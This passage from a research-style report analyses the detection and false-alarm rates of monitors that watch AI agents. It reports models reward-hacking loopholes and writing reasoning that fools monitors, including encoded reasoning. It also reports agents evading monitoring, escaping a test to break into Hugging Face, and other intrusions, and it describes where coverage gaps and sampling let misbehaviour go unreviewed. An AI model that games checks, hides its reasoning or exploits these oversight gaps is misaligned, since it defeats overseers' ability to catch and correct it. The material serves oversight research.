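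People's estimates improved slightly more with the six-fact AI, which had information they lacked, than with the four-fact AI, by 6.2 percentage points against 6.0. The gap was larger, 6.9 against 5.3, for those who also saw a new kind of explanation that highlighted the facts through which the AI added information. The published averages suggest that the six-fact AI, despite having over twice the complementary information, was more useful only with this explanation. With an ordinary explanation or none, it improved people's estimates by about 5.9 points, while the four-fact AI must have improved them by about 6.3 if the groups were about equal in size.

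Guo and colleagues also applied the measure to chest X-rays, with a blood test for heart trouble as the outcome. Each of the five AI models added information to the radiologists' written reports, and vice versa, so a hospital that used only the better of the two would lose information.

Combining human and AI judgment is harder in practice than in theory. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

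Guo and colleagues analysed data from an earlier study in which 5,524 participants judged whether videos were genuine, with and without predictions from an AI that was right about 65% of the time. They scored each set of judgments against everything that could be learned from the AI, the people and seven visible features of the videos. The AI's predictions held about 65% of the attainable value, people's unaided judgments about 15%, and the judgments people made after seeing the AI's predictions about 30%. More than half of the value in the AI's predictions therefore did not reach the final decision. One visible feature, a flickering face, would have added more to people's judgments than to the AI's, which suggests that people had not made full use of a sign they could see.

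## Measured performance of monitors that watch AI agents

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor, usually another language model, can read it. Intrusion detectors lack this source of information. An agent that plans to cheat may write down the plan before anything suspicious appears in its output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information to work out how much an ideal monitor could learn from this reasoning, and then tests real monitors.

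### The information in an agent's reasoning

Their model has four variables: the prompt X, the reasoning Z, the output O, and an attribute Y that the overseer cares about, such as whether the agent's code cheats on its tests. They assume that Y depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt, so the reasoning is useful only as a clue to the output. The monitor sees X and Z and must predict Y.

An ideal monitor knows exactly how likely each output is after each piece of reasoning. The uplift, δ, is its accuracy minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

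0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

where the conditional mutual information is in natural units (0.693 per bit). The uplift cannot be negative because an ideal monitor is free to ignore the reasoning.

The proof of the upper limit first considers a single prompt. Without the reasoning, the best guess is the more likely label. Reading the reasoning shifts the label probabilities, and accuracy cannot rise by more than the total size of the shift. By Pinsker's inequality, that total is at most the square root of twice the relative entropy between the new and old probabilities. Averaged over prompts and reasoning, the relative entropy is I(Y; Z | X).

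The published limit on the accuracy gain can be halved, to √(I(Y; Z | X) / 2). If the probability of cheating rises by 10 points, the probability of not cheating falls by 10, so the total shift is 20 points but accuracy gains at most 10. For example, reasoning that raises accuracy from 50% to 55% on an evenly split attribute provides 0.005 nats of information. The published limit is then 10 points, and the sharper limit is 5 points, which equals the actual gain.

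Neither limit is informative for rare hazards. If a monitor with the running example's error rates read the reasoning, it would provide 0.0055 bits per case, and the published formula would allow an uplift of up to 8.7 points. The true uplift is zero because a flagged case is still 92% likely to be harmless, so "harmless" is the most accurate guess with or without a flag. An overseer with a high cost ratio would still benefit from the alert. An uplift above zero therefore proves that the reasoning is informative, but reasoning that gives no uplift may still be useful.

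### Necessary but not sufficient

Reasoning can determine the output and still say nothing about the hazard. The chain rule splits the information as follows:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The information the reasoning carries about the output is the sum of what it carries about the hazard and what it carries about everything else in the output. Neither part can be negative, so reasoning that carries no information about the output carries none about the hazard and cannot provide any uplift.

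An agent's reasoning can be informative about its output without helping a monitor detect cheating. Suppose an agent can solve a task with either of two algorithms, and can either write honest code or hard-code the expected test answers, with all four combinations equally likely. If its reasoning reveals only which algorithm it chose, the reasoning provides 1 bit of information about the output and 0 bits about cheating.

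This qualifies an argument by Emmons and colleagues, whose experiments found that agents are easier to monitor on tasks they can only solve by reasoning in writing. On such tasks the reasoning must carry information about the output, but the theory does not guarantee that this information concerns the part that interests the overseer. The theory also does not cover hazards that are not properties of an output, such as whether a model has detected that it is being tested.

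### Where real monitors fall short

A real monitor has to guess what the agent will do and then judge whether that would be misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues show that its error, measured as the average relative entropy between the ideal monitor's probabilities and its own, is at most the sum of two parts:

- The information gap is the error in predicting the output from the reasoning. It is large if the agent reasons in a code that the monitor can't read.
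- The elicitation error is the error in judging an output, even one the monitor has predicted perfectly. It is large if the monitor accepts a plausible excuse or has vague instructions.

The difference in accuracy between the ideal monitor and the real one is at most √(2 × error). Under the logarithmic score, the monitor's probabilities improve the overseer's expected score over an ideal forecast from the prompt alone by exactly I(Y; Z | X) minus the error. If the error is larger than I(Y; Z | X), an overseer who believes the monitor does worse than one who uses the prompt-only forecast, as with the mislabelled 90% alert.

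Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because current models are poor at hiding reasoning in code. For a model that can hide its reasoning well, they suggest using a copy of the model as the monitor, which removes the information gap. A copy that understood the agent's plan but withheld it would still have a large elicitation error.

### Training against a monitor

The experiments used small Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, trained by trial and error on three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, a program could pass by hard-coding the answers to two visible tests. In the maths task, the checker accepted any negative number. In the third task, the model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and even a trivial statement passed if it compiled. Another small Qwen model read the prompt and reasoning, but not the output, and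 judged whether the trained model was cheating.

The first of three training schemes rewarded the model only for passing the flawed check. The second added a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged honest, and the third also added a reward for mutual information between reasoning and output. To estimate that information, the researchers had the model answer each prompt 16 times and compared how likely each answer was given its own reasoning with how likely it was on average across all 16 pieces of reasoning. The estimate is biased downwards, so some averages were negative.

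The table shows the final results. The last column is the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything, assuming the published accuracy and cheating rate are based on the same set of answers labeled as cheating.

| Task | Reward for | Cheating rate | Monitor accuracy | Never firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Passing the check | 96% | 92% | 4% |
| Coding | … and fooling the monitor | 72% | 28% | 28% |
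| Coding | … and mutual information | 12% | 89% | 88% |
| Maths | Passing the check | 99% | 32% | 1% |
| Maths | … and fooling the monitor | 97% | 6% | 3% |
| Maths | … and mutual information | 1% | 94% | 99% |
| Lean | Passing the check | 85% | 16% | 15% |
| Lean | … and fooling the monitor | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Lean | … and mutual information | 26% | 51% | 74% |

On the maths and Lean tasks, the monitor missed most of the cheating even when training did not reward the models for fooling it. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine and then gave an answer that used the loophole. When training did reward them for getting past the monitor, it missed more of the cheating on every task.

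The mutual-information reward greatly reduced cheating, and the share of genuinely correct answers rose from 25% to 71% in coding, from 1% to 19% in maths and from 1% to 23% in Lean. Anwar and colleagues present the higher monitor accuracy as evidence that the reasoning stayed informative, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because once the models had mostly stopped cheating, a monitor that never fired would have been about as accurate, or more so, on all three tasks. Separate miss and false positive rates would show whether the monitor could still catch the remaining cheats.

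A separate check supports this interpretation better. Another language model scored from 0 to 4 how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer. Compared with the models trained to fool the monitor, the score rose from 1.7 to 2.6 in coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 in Lean. It barely changed in maths, where those models already scored 3.3.

A reward for mutual information could also teach a model to copy its answer into its reasoning, which would raise the estimate without making the reasoning more honest. In Lean, 53% of the reasoning texts contained the complete answer. Removing the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points on any task, so copying doesn't explain the results. The researchers also told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the reward worked. The model repeated its answers more often, but a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases.

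Their last experiment shows that the mutual information estimate can't detect whether the monitor understands the reasoning. A model with 3 billion parameters had to solve simple equations while convincing the monitor that it would get them wrong. Without the information reward, it left steps out of its reasoning, and the monitor rejected nearly all its answers, although about 60% were right. With the reward, in one of five runs the model gave up fooling the monitor, in three it partly succeeded, and in one it began to write in a code the monitor couldn't follow. The coded run had the highest mutual information, because the researchers measured information by what the model itself could read. The model also got most of its answers wrong in that run, which suggests that small models can't yet reason well in such a code.

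### Error rates on a benchmark

The training experiments used one weak monitor, whereas *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases. The cases come in pairs, one misbehaving and one harmless response to the same task, so the base rate of misbehavior is 50%. The benchmark covers three kinds of misbehavior: breaches of safety rules and permissions, answers that follow a misleading hint, and specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task but not its purpose.

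Labelling such cases is difficult because a wrong answer can be an honest mistake. The researchers kept a misleading-hint case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. For specification gaming, they put temptations in the prompts and had two reviewers check the responses.

The table gives the results for four of the monitors. In the direct format, the monitor gave only a verdict, and in the evidence format it also had to quote the passages that showed misbehaviour.

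| Monitor | Misses, direct | False positives, direct | Misses, evidence | False positives, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash in the direct format has a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 36%. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can be calculated as the entropy of the alert minus the entropy that remains once the truth is known. With a base rate of 1 in 10, the monitor flags 40.9% of cases, and

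I = H(0.409) − 0.1 × H(0.85) − 0.9 × H(0.36) = 0.976 − 0.061 − 0.848 = 0.067 bits

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p. The hazard's entropy is 0.469 bits, so the uncertainty coefficient is 0.14. The same calculation for a rarer hazard gives a much lower figure:

| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per hit | Uncertainty coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in the benchmark) | 70% | 0.4 | 0.19 |
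| 1 in 10 | 21% | 3.8 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.24% | 423 | 0.065 |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the alert is worth acting on only if a miss is more than 423 times as bad as a false alarm. The product of the detection rate and the true negative rate is 0.54 in every row, so it would not reveal this requirement.

Asking for evidence more than halves this monitor's misses, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 its uncertainty coefficient falls from 0.065 to 0.040. Each extra hit comes with about 2,700 extra false alarms. Across all 22 models, those with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (correlation −0.54).

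Performance also varies widely between kinds of misbehaviour, which the overall figures do not show. For rare hazards, Gemini-2.5-Flash in the direct format provides about 1.2 bits per hazard on misleading hints, 1.0 on safety breaches and 0.2 on specification gaming, where it misses 21% of cases and flags 55% of harmless ones. The running example's detector provides 5.5 bits per hazard.

These rates are probably worse than a company would see in practice. The benchmark focuses on inexpensive models, because monitors have to read a lot of text, and newer monitors are likely to be better. Its harmless cases are also unusually hard, because many are responses to prompts that tempt a model to misbehave, so ordinary work should trigger fewer false alarms.

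Training a monitor on one known kind of misbehaviour can make it worse at detecting another. After a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained on insecure code, its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to almost zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. Testing it only on insecure code would not have revealed this increase.

### What counts as one case

An agent at work produces a continuous stream of activity, without the predefined cases of a benchmark. An evaluator can count each action, conversation or incident as a case, much as network analysts can count packets or connections, and this choice can greatly change a monitor's score.

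*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tests a monitor that estimates, just before each model call, whether the call will leak a secret. The monitor is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the agent's internal activity at that moment. In each test episode, the agent holds a secret, such as a password for deploying software, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret over as many as 20 rounds.

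Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in harmless practice episodes. He then ran it on 89 new episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, which leaked the secret in 38 and refused throughout in the other 51. The probe flagged 31 of the 38 leaking calls (82%) and 5.5% of calls in the episodes where the agent refused. A commercial text monitor that flagged about as many harmless calls caught only 10 leaks.

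Only 24% of the probe's flags were correct, because just 38 of the 1,825 scored calls were leaks. If a person briefly checks each flag, that means about four checks for each leak caught. If a flag stops the agent, the share of episodes flagged matters more, and 59% of the refusing episodes had at least one flag. A typical refusing episode had 23 calls, so if flags occurred independently on 5% of calls, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%. The observed 59% is a little lower because flags cluster in the same episodes.

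The two ways of counting give these results for the same probe at the same threshold:

| | One call | One episode |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2.1% | 43% |
| Detection rate | 82% | at least 82% |
| False positive rate | 5.5% | 59% |
| Uncertainty coefficient | about 0.37 | 0.04 to 0.23 |

The last column gives a range because the value depends on whether any of the other seven leaking episodes had a flag before the leak. Either way, an alert about an episode is less informative than an alert about a call.

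A stricter threshold, which stopped about 5% of refusing episodes, caught only 10 of the 38 leaks. When Raghav set that threshold on the probe's training episodes, it stopped 29% of refusing episodes in the test instead of 5%. He recommends using the lenient threshold to send calls for review and the strict one, set on fresh data, to stop an agent.

The probe mostly detects that a disclosure is coming, whether or not the disclosure breaks a rule. Even when the operator's rule allowed the agent to share the value, the probe flagged nearly every disclosure that came right after the agent had read it. A simple text classifier that Raghav trained on the same labelled calls did nearly as well, so the agent's internal activity added little information beyond what was in the text.

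### Alerts in deployment

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on about five months of monitoring its own coding agents. Its monitor, a language model that saw the agents' reasoning and actions, had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task). About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, which went to people for review. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. No conversation reached the highest severity.

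These figures put a limit on the false positive rate. If there were 10 million trajectories and each conversation counts as one, at most 1 in 10,000 harmless trajectories raised an alert that reached a person. The figures give no such assurance about misses. Even if all 1,000 alerts were true, the monitor's performance would depend on how much misbehaviour there was:

| Misbehaving trajectories in 10 million | Highest possible detection rate | Highest possible uncertainty coefficient |
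|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.008 |

A low number of alerts is therefore consistent with well-behaved agents and a good monitor, or with frequent misbehaviour and a poor one.

Monitors miss some hazards because they never see them. The overall detection rate is the share of hazards that pass through the monitor multiplied by the share of those that it flags. OpenAI said in March that its monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (Diario TI, 2026), a Spanish-language comparison of the three companies' systems, reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system that summer. They found that about 10% of the coding traffic it should have covered between May and July may have gone unreviewed, and that an agent could postpone monitoring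 indefinitely by never handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws. Hazards may be more common in unreviewed traffic, since an agent may deliberately avoid the monitor.

In the most serious known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that when the company later replayed the recorded behaviour through its improved monitors, they would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, the monitors caught a real escape during training within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

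OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the improved system, which has four automated layers before the human response. Probes check the model's internal activity, a language model reviews the activity they flag, an agent investigates what the reviewer flags, and a further automated investigation follows. This design extends the two-stage search. Diario TI reports that, outside the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, alerts reach people only during working hours and alerts about internal coding traffic are switched off.

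OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who run its models in their own software, states that the monitoring system does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's older interfaces. It also states that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

Anthropic reviews records of internal use after the fact. An automated second stage removes false positives, leaving about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to read, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the company's August 2026 risk report. About half of the text from Anthropic's agent software goes through the main monitor at some point, and the company only samples some other traffic, at rates of 0.2% or less.

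According to Diario TI, the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems were in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. The incidents spanned seven test runs. If the sampling was random and counted each run once, the chance that it included at least one of them was 1 − 0.998⁷, or 1.4%, so even a perfect monitor would almost certainly have missed them all.

METR reviewed the August report in October 2026. It agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. It pointed to slow human review, areas with reduced coverage, and simple ways to switch off monitoring, and it judged the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence. In an earlier three-week test, David Rein of METR had found that very basic manipulation fooled Anthropic's monitors and that changing one setting made them much less likely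 to see the traffic at all.

Alert counts from different companies or periods are hard to compare. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got around monitors and other safeguards, according to an Axios report summarised in Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). That is many times OpenAI's 1,000 alerts in March, but the later figure covers two companies, includes behaviour that they deliberately provoked in tests, and may be based on a different way of counting incidents.

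### Counting the misses

Calculating a monitor's detection rate and uncertainty coefficient requires an estimate of how many cases it missed, and the most direct way to get one is to review a random sample of the cases it did not flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity its probes do not flag to the next layer of monitoring. Each miss found in that sample represents about 20 misses in all the unflagged activity.

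Even a 5% sample is small when the hazard is rare. In the running example, reviewing about 4,900 silent cases would find half a miss on average, with a 60% chance of finding none. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that there were fewer than 59 misses. Given the 90 hits, the detection rate could then be anywhere from 61% to 100%. If a 0.2% sample found none, the limit would be about 1,500 misses, and the detection rate could be as low as 6%. The sample also reveals only the misses that the next layer detects, so any behaviour that both the probes and the language model checking them miss stays uncounted.

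Reviewers can find more of the misbehaviour that monitors miss, for the same effort, by looking where it is more likely. OpenAI uses AI judges to search for past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. It found that these were about twice as likely to contain misbehaviour, so reviewing them would roughly halve the work per miss found. This would not reveal misbehaviour that users failed to notice, so estimating the total still requires a random sample of the other conversations.

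In a planted test, the evaluator runs the monitor on examples of misbehaviour that they have made or recorded, and measures the share it flags. If the running example's detector flags 90% of planted hazards and does equally well on natural ones, its 90 confirmed hits imply 100 hazards in all and 10 misses. But if it catches only half of the natural hazards, the same 90 hits imply 180 hazards and 90 misses. The replay of the Hugging Face incident is reassuring about that kind of attack, but it is a single case that OpenAI's engineers already knew about. One success in one attempt shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is above 5%.

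Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* found that models which often reason about what their evaluators want respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so tests would overstate how often those models misbehave. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. Tests need to become more realistic to stay informative as models get better at spotting artificial details.

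Hazards that staff find without a monitor's help can be used to estimate the monitor's detection rate. OpenAI said in March that its monitor had flagged everything its employees had reported, as well as other cases. If there were 20 such reports, the detection rate would be above 86% with 95% confidence, but only for misbehaviour that employees notice. In Illinois, alerts led staff to seven of eleven known attacks, which gives a detection rate of 64% by the same method. If people and monitors tend to notice the same conspicuous cases, this method overstates the detection rate for other cases.

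Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that between 39% and 58% of alarms were about safe behaviour in four combinations of dataset and monitor. The monitors' own scores did not separate these false alarms from the true ones, so the researchers trained a model to rank the alarms by how likely each was to be safe. They used positive-unlabelled learning, which works from a few labelled cases of one kind and a large unlabelled mixture. The labelled cases were verified safe trajectories that had raised no alarm.

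The verified examples are safe behaviour that the monitor accepted, so they may look quite different from the false alarms, which are safe behaviour that it rejected. Yan and colleagues correct for this by shifting the safe examples towards the boundary between silence and alarm, and by treating ambiguous alarms more gently in training. An auditor who could check only 5% of the alarms would find a third more false alarms with their method than with the best earlier one. The method's average precision was 0.64, compared with 0.39 to 0.58 for alarms in random order.

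An auditor can use this ranking to decide which alerts to check first, but it covers only cases that raised an alert, so it can't be used to measure misses. Applying the same approach to silent cases would miss many hazards, because the labelled examples would be confirmed hazards, and those are mostly the ones that the monitor caught. In Illinois, a model trained on them would recognise noisy network scans but find few of the intruders who had logged in with valid passwords. The approach could work if the confirmed hazards were a random sample of all hazards. For example, if people had confirmed a random half, the model would also recognise the other half, and the total would be twice the confirmed number.
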